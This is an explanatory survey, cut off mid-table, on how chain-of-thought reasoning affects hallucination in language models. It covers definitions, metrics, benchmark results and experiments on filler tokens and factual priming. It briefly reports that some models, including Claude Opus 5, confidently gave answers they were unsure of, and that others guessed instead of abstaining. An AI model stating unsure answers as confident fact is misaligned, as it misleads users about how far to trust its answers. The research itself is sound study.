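# Chain-of-thought reasoning and hallucination: when reasoning helps a language model get facts right and when it leads the model to invent them

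## What reasoning models, hallucination and source grounding are

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Many current ones are reasoning models, which write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model is commonly said to hallucinate when it states something false, or something its source does not support, as fluently as it states what is true. Longer reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but its effect on factual accuracy is less clear. The question became pressing in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more often than the earlier o1 on questions about people. The disagreement since then is partly about the models themselves and partly the result of people using the same words for different things.

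### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. No step in this loop looks up facts. Each token influences the ones that follow, whether the user typed it or the model generated it.

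The probabilities come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during pretraining by having the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The information about the world that the weights then hold is called the model's parametric knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, explains why this knowledge has gaps. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out if the date appeared rarely or never in its training data. The model can still produce a date, because dates usually follow the words "was born on". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to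 reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

After pretraining, developers refine the model through post-training. They have it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward good outputs (reinforcement learning). Post-training can teach abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It also produces reasoning models.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

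Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, without changing the model. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The answer works out that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary example would give only the 11. With these examples in its prompt, Google's PaLM model wrote out its own steps for new problems and beat the previous best result on a standard set of school mathematics questions. Later that year, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) obtained a similar effect without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

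When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. It did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The gain from reasoning therefore depended on meaningful steps that came before the answer, where the network could use them as input. These controls used arithmetic problems, so they don't show what a chain of thought does for a question of fact.

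A reasoning model needs no such prompt, because its developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described its training method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero generated 16 responses to each training question. A simple program checked each final answer against the known solution or, for coding tasks, ran the code. Responses also earned a reward for putting their reasoning between special markers. Training then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. During training, the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, as the model checked its steps and started again when they failed. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

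The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a false statement in the middle of a chain of thought did not lower R1-Zero's reward as long as the final answer was correct. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the result. For the released model, R1, the company added supervised fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

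A reasoning trace is the chain of thought that a model writes for one question, and reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model reasons. Many recent models are hybrids that can answer with or without a chain of thought. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controls differ: Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have an on/off switch, OpenAI's gpt-oss has low, medium and high settings, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS accepts a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Researchers can also lengthen the reasoning without such a setting. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with several open models by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

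Switching off a hybrid model's reasoning does not always stop it from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave competition problems to the hybrid model Qwen3-8B in its no-thinking mode, and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. Qwen3-8B left the space for its chain of thought empty and then reasoned inside the answer. Its answers averaged 4,062 tokens, against 1,729 for the older model, and contained words such as "wait" and "hmm" that the older model never produced. Another language model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the no-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. These percentages probably overstate how often the models reason unprompted, since the paper's sample prompt includes a request for step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with the older model is better evidence. *Path-Lock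 Expert* (2026) also reports that released hybrid models do not fully separate the two modes. An experiment that compares a hybrid model's two modes may therefore be comparing more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none.

Users cannot make the comparison with some of the newest models because they cannot turn reasoning off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Adaptive thinking* describes models that adjust the amount of reasoning to each request, with the user setting at most an effort level. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that return an error if a request tries to disable thinking. Users can still disable thinking in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below.

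### Answering from memory and answering from a source

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from parametric knowledge, without documents or search. An example is "Who designed this bridge?" put to a chatbot without a search tool. In a source-grounded task, the answer must rest on text that the user supplies or the model retrieves, such as when a model summarises a contract or answers a patient's question from a clinical guideline.

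A closed-book answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, whereas a source-grounded answer is correct if it agrees with the source. Readers often want a source-grounded answer to follow the source even where the source is wrong, because they want to learn what the document contains. However, a model given a document still has its parametric knowledge. It processes the document with the same weights it uses for everything else, so information from training can end up in the answer.

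### What counts as a hallucination

A factual hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied source does not support, even if it is true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, makes much the same distinction.

A statement can be true and still be unfaithful to its source, which is easiest to see in a summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that reduce a BBC news article to one sentence. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative candidacy for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A model's summary referred to "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct, but it came from the model's training. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and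 there is no such MP. The article supports neither detail, so a reader who had only the article could not tell that the year was right and the name was invented.

Early studies differ in emphasis on how often such additions are true. Human annotators working for Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and judged over 90% of the information added from outside the article to be wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found that much of the unsupported content in summaries was consistent with world knowledge, and thought it could give readers useful background. The systems of that period were far weaker than today's, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The question of whether true additions are acceptable is still relevant. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them if they improved the summary, which may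 suit a news digest but would be a poor rule for a legal file.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat falsehood as a separate problem of "factuality". Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and someone asks it, after the Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong, but under this definition it has not hallucinated. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, adopt a similar definition and acknowledge that a claim that conflicts with a Wikipedia article may still agree with some other text from training. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that researchers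 are still settling the categories. Closed-book tests usually avoid this problem by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so they measure falsehood.

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in research on reasoning models. Hu and colleagues use it to mean that a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is separate from faithfulness to a source, because a model can summarise a document accurately while its chain of thought misrepresents how it arrived at the summary.

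Some authors prefer the term confabulation, which means filling a gap in knowledge with plausible invented detail, without intent to deceive. To hallucinate ordinarily means to perceive something that is not there, and Kalai and colleagues keep the word while acknowledging that the error in language models "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Confabulation, a term from clinical work on memory disorders, describes closed-book invention well. Bang and colleagues, for example, use "confabulate" for a model that describes the stock of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop. The term fits less well when a model misreads a document that contains the answer.

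Fan and colleagues distinguish hallucination from errors of logic and arithmetic, such as "1+1=3". Kalai and colleagues define hallucination more broadly. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, which they class as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets such questions right by spelling the word out letter by letter. Anyone who counts these errors as hallucinations will therefore find that reasoning reduces hallucination, although the improvement has nothing to do with remembering facts. A benchmark can also mix errors of reasoning and fact unnoticed. FRAMES, one of the tests Zhao and colleagues used, requires several steps of inference as well as recall, and its grader marks an answer wrong whether the model had a fact wrong or combined correct facts badly.

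### How researchers measure hallucination

On a closed-book test with short answers, each response is correct (*c* in the table), incorrect (*i*) or an abstention (*a*). Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 45. Model B gets 50 right, gets 35 wrong and abstains on 15.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
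| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i* + *a*) | 40% | 50% |
| Answer rate | (*c* + *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *a*) | 55% | 85% |
| Hallucination ratio | *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*) | 15% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct responses | *i* / (*i* + *a*) | 25% | 70% |
| Error rate among attempted questions | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | 27% | 41% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | *c* − *i* | 25 | 15 |

Model B gives 10 more right answers than Model A, but it also hallucinates 20 more wrong ones. B is therefore better only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

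The hallucination ratio, which Zhao and colleagues report, is the chance that a question ends in a false answer. The error rate among attempted questions matters to a user who has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. The error rate among non-correct responses shows how often a model that fails to produce the right answer guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, uses this rate and an index based on right minus wrong answers. It also has a fourth grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, and counts these among the non-correct responses.

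The measures can rank models differently. A third model might give 80 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 5 abstentions. Its hallucination ratio would be 15%, the same as Model A's. Its rate among non-correct responses would be 75%, worse than Model B's, because only 20 of its responses are non-correct and 15 of those are wrong answers.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a reported hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions the model did not get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Comparing the 81% directly with another benchmark's hallucination ratio would make the model seem far worse than it was.

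Accuracy alone can mislead just as badly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Its later reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The two models were almost equally accurate, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, almost entirely because it abstained less often.

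Long answers contain many statements, so Fan and colleagues split them into single claims and report the share of checkable claims that fail. A model that declines to answer adds no claims to this count, and the result cannot be compared with a rate per question. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. It shows whether a model can produce a fact at all, which a single attempt may not show, but it doesn't count the wrong answers that come with the right one.

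The wording of the prompt can change the result even within one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models they tested to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, those models abstained on more than 80% of the questions.

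## How often reasoning models hallucinate when answering from memory

The debate began in April 2025 with results from PersonQA, OpenAI's closed-book test of publicly available facts about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety testing report published with the two new models, also gives their accuracy and their results on SimpleQA.

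| Test and measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but was also more accurate. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more right answers and more wrong ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to its small size, since smaller models know less about the world. OpenAI also said that more research was needed to understand the cause.

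The numbers fit this explanation. OpenAI does not say whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. If it is a share of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA and o3 attempted 92%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The error rate among attempted questions was about 25% for o1 and 36% for o3, an increase that would be expected if the extra questions were harder. If the hallucination rate covers only attempted questions, o1 attempted about 56% and o3 about 88%, which supports the same conclusion.

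Comparing o1 with o3 cannot show how reasoning affects factual accuracy, because both are reasoning models. They may also differ in size, training data and post-training, any of which could change how readily a model guesses. Hallucination rates differ just as widely among models that don't reason at length. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions generated from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The non-reasoning models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b abstained on 56%.

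A better experiment uses one model and changes only how much it reasons. Researchers can turn reasoning on and off to test whether it helps, or compare effort levels to test whether more of it helps. So far, these two methods have given different results.

### More reasoning in the same model

Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in 14 reasoning models, none of which could search or use other tools. They asked the models 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". FRAMES questions usually require several facts. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died, a model must recall both the year and the album.

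The researchers varied how much each model reasoned, using a method that depended on the model. They ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort, and gave Gemini 2.5 budgets of 256 to 2,048 reasoning tokens. For the Qwen3 models and the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, they inserted "Wait" into the reasoning up to 12 times. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with two.

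Accuracy changed little as reasoning effort increased. o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost identical on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5, whose accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points when its reasoning budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smallest budget often cut it off before it had finished reasoning.

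The number of wrong answers changed much more, and in both directions.

| Model | Change in hallucination ratio on SimpleQA with more reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

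GPT-5 mini's increase came as its average chain of thought grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. xAI's Grok-3 mini also improved on the other two tests, by 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started poorly and improved, but still hallucinated more than comparable open models. Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, and most of the other models fluctuated without a trend.

Zhao and colleagues took the questions on which a model hallucinated at only one of two effort levels and checked whether its response at the other level was a correct answer or an abstention. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high effort were on questions the model had declined at low effort, and the rest were on questions it had answered correctly. On the other two tests, more than 85% were on questions it had declined.

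The improvements, too, came mainly from a change in how often the models answered rather than abstained. Of the SimpleQA questions on which Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating at high effort, it abstained on 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the abstention share was 88.8%. Some of these switches would occur between any two runs because the models choose their words partly at random, but chance is unlikely to explain a net rise of 25 points. The study does not establish why more reasoning made some models answer more often and others less often, although the chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b contain signs of growing and unjustified confidence.

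A summary score can hide this effect. Zhao and colleagues calculated an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, it is 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*). GPT-5's score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold, but its hallucination ratio rose by 9 points. Replacing an abstention with a wrong answer adds 1 to the denominator, while replacing it with a right answer also adds 2 to the numerator, so a few extra right answers can offset a larger number of extra wrong ones.

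Four models tested on SimpleQA hallucinated far more often without the instruction to answer only when sure. The hallucination ratio passed 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for both o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning still did not consistently reduce hallucinations. For these models, the instruction made more difference than the effort setting.

Extra computation did reduce hallucinations when the researchers used it for repeated attempts. They put each question to five models up to 15 times and took the most common response. The hallucination ratio fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, while accuracy mostly stayed the same. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions. A likely reason is that guesses vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's did when Kalai asked for his birthday, so "I don't know" can be the most common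 response. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, however, two thirds of the avoided errors became correct answers.

### Reasoning switched on and off

More reasoning seldom helps, but some may still be better than none. Zhao and colleagues also compared six of the models with a modest amount of reasoning and with reasoning off (or, for GPT-5, set to "minimal"). The table gives their SimpleQA results, with answer rates calculated by adding right and wrong answers.

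| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Answer rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 44.6% → 56.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97.4% → 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 41.7% → 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 60.5% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80.9% → 33.3% |
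| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 52.6% → 36.5% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 answered more questions, got twice as many right and made fewer errors, so greater caution cannot explain the improvement. The two Qwen3 models answered very few questions correctly with or without reasoning, and reasoning helped them only by making them abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered much more often with reasoning, but its error rate among attempted questions fell only from 70% to 68%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are less reliable because the two conditions used different prompts, and the one used with reasoning also told the model to use all of its reasoning tokens.

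Accuracy gains were larger on FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Its hallucination ratio also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it had abstained on 75% of the questions at the minimal reasoning setting.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio was 82% with minimal reasoning, 41% at low effort and about 56% at high effort. GPT-5's ratio fell from 24.5% to 14.9% and then rose to about 24% across the same levels, and its accuracy improved little beyond low effort. Both models hallucinated least at low effort on this test, so comparing only two effort levels could suggest either that reasoning prevents hallucinations or that it causes them.

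### Evidence from other kinds of question

Questions about things that do not exist test abstention directly, since they have no correct answer to recall. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token text collection. They then asked models what each one meant, when or where it originated, and whether it existed. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

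In this test, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less when it reasoned more. Between low and medium effort, its hallucination rate fell from 55% to 41% on questions about the meaning of invented terms, and from 73% to 44% on questions about their place of origin. The rate also fell for every other type of question. On SimpleQA, however, the same model's wrong answers rose by 25 points between low and high effort. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because reasoning about the parts of a made-up term could show that it is fake but wouldn't help the model remember who won a real but obscure award.

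At medium and high effort, the model often reached its token limit while still reasoning, and Jung and Gonen calculated its hallucination rates only from the responses it finished. The reported rate at medium effort may therefore be too low, if the model tended to run out of tokens on questions it would have got wrong.

Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but they compare different models, so their conclusion has the same weakness as the comparison of o1 with o3. Their conclusion also depends on the models chosen. A 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 67% of questions about the meaning of invented terms, far more than most of the non-reasoning models, but Google's Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, hallucinated on 87%. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about fabricated and obscure items and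 found that the effect of reasoning on abstention varied between models.

Reasoning had almost no effect on how often newer models hallucinated in one test from *HalluWorld* (2026). The questions were about a synthetic grid world, so the test does not measure recall of facts from training. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases with reasoning disabled, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the maximum reasoning setting.

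Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit in medicine. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, they tested 11 models on seven tasks, and chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

Differences in the tasks explain much of the contrast with SimpleQA. Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a set of seven medical tests, only four of which resemble closed-book recall of obscure facts. These four ask a model to match papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with their titles, links or identification numbers. The other three ask it to judge whether a suggested answer is correct, notice that none of the listed options is right, or recognise that a question is nonsense. The 86.4% figure does not separate the two groups.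 The study's definition of hallucination also includes logical inconsistency. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and the rest to other failures such as gaps in knowledge.

Kim and colleagues obtained the chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. Their experiment therefore resembles switching reasoning on, which also helped most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. It does not show that a model already reasoning at length would benefit from reasoning longer. One of the scores that Kim and colleagues describe awards one point for a right answer and deducts only a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so a guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right.

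### Current models

Most of the controlled experiments used models that developers have since replaced. For current models, the best public source of closed-book results is AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of difficult specialist questions. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three of the models they tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The highest-scoring model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an index only slightly above zero.

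In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the benchmark, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it than on the original, and the two sets of scores are not comparable. The company publishes only some of the questions. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that developers have gained little from training on the public ones.

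The benchmark's right-minus-wrong index is now called the net score, and its hallucination rate still covers only non-correct responses. At the start of November 2026 the leading models were different on each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | not listed |
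| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which is more than two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. Carbon therefore gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

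Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining often. Argon was not among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. Both Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort, so a model can reason at length and still abstain when it lacks the answer. The results do not show whether these models would abstain less often with less reasoning.

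Claude Fable 5.1 was 68% accurate at its maximum effort setting and 67% at the next setting down. This small difference is consistent with the flat accuracy Zhao and colleagues found in older models, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the number of wrong answers changed.

Developers' own tests in 2026 show a pattern similar to what OpenAI found in o3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on hard questions that the company wrote for internal use. Without web search, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently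 gave an answer it was unsure of.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was lower by less than the margin of error, so the additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right.

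## How reasoning helps a model recall facts it cannot state directly

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work out, such as "Who wrote this book?" Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers with reasoning as at its minimal reasoning setting on SimpleQA, where most questions ask for a single fact. Experiments published in 2026 suggest two causes. Extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, and the related facts that a model writes down can make the answer easier to recall.

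### Up to 100 attempts at each question

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on and off. A hybrid model uses the same weights in both modes, so its parametric knowledge does not change. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items came from four templates, which ask for the maker of a product, a musician's record label, the author of a work or a person's spouse. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct.

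Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2 of 100 attempts with reasoning and in none without it. With reasoning, one attempt picked at random from the 100 has a 2% chance of being right, so pass@1 is 2%. Ten attempts picked at random have a 19% chance of including at least one right answer, so pass@10 is 19%, and all 100 are certain to include one. In general, if *c* of *n* attempts are right, pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*.

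In this example, reasoning raises pass@100 from 0% to 100%, but a user who asks once still has only a 2% chance of getting the right answer. Asking 100 times would hardly help, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which two responses are right. A high pass@100 is therefore weak evidence that any single response is correct.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the score, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The gain was smaller when models answered each question only once. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions (the figures with reasoning exclude a few questions).

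The widening gap, still present at 100 attempts, suggests that reasoning brings up answers the model almost never gives without it. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, it would raise pass@1 but barely change pass@100, since 100 attempts without reasoning would turn up those answers anyway. Wang and colleagues found that hybrid models sometimes reason even in their no-thinking mode, but that would shrink the gap rather than create it.

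Reasoning might also help because some questions that look simple require several steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels such questions, and about 90% of its items need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the questions labelled as complex. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not rule out that it gave no benefit on those questions. The complex group was small and the estimates were imprecise, so they could have missed a modest difference, but breaking questions into parts is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

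### More tokens, more computation

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do if it answers a question immediately. Each token it generates before answering adds another pass through all the layers, and later tokens can use the results. In principle, then, a chain of thought could help even if its words meant nothing. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer.

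To test it, they replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. When the model answered with this filler, its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The filler might instead have worked because training made the model better at answering in its reasoning mode, whatever the trace contains. To test this, the researchers ran the model in the same mode with "Let me think." written only once. It did consistently worse than with the long filler. The two versions differed only in length, so the extra tokens themselves must have helped.

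One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The long filler also led to 2018, while the single sentence led to a wrong answer. One case is weak evidence because answers vary between attempts, but it shows that a trace with no useful content can come before a better answer.

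On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of *k*. When the model gave a single answer, however, filler produced most of the gain, reaching 26.2% compared with about 28% for real reasoning. The meaning of the trace therefore seems to matter most for facts that the model rarely produces.

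Evidence from other models is mixed. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help the models they tested on arithmetic. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and filler tokens raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. They could also read the recalled facts from the network's internal state at the filler tokens. The filler may have helped with either the recall or the addition, however, and a large Qwen3 model gained nothing on the addition questions. *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no effect from up to 1,000 filler tokens when recent frontier models answered a range of benchmarks without a chain of thought. The buffer effect is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it does not hold for language models in general.

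### Related facts as cues

When a model reasons about a simple factual question, it usually lists candidate answers, mentions related facts or describes a plan for searching, and seldom derives the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that mentioning related facts helps the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. The idea comes from research on human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

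To test this, the researchers used a language model to extract the factual statements from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces. They removed statements that only repeated the question, then those that revealed either the correct answer or the one Gemini had given. They then gave Gemini the remaining statements and asked the question again with reasoning turned off.

The list of facts made the prompt longer, which might have helped by itself. As a control, the researchers gave the model a text of similar length that repeated a sentence saying there was no factual information. The real facts worked considerably better. They also worked better than filler of the same length when the list replaced the model's own reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

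The filter removed a fact only if it linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped clearly more than the control text. Copying the answer from the list therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal:

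| What the model had before answering | Its answer |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
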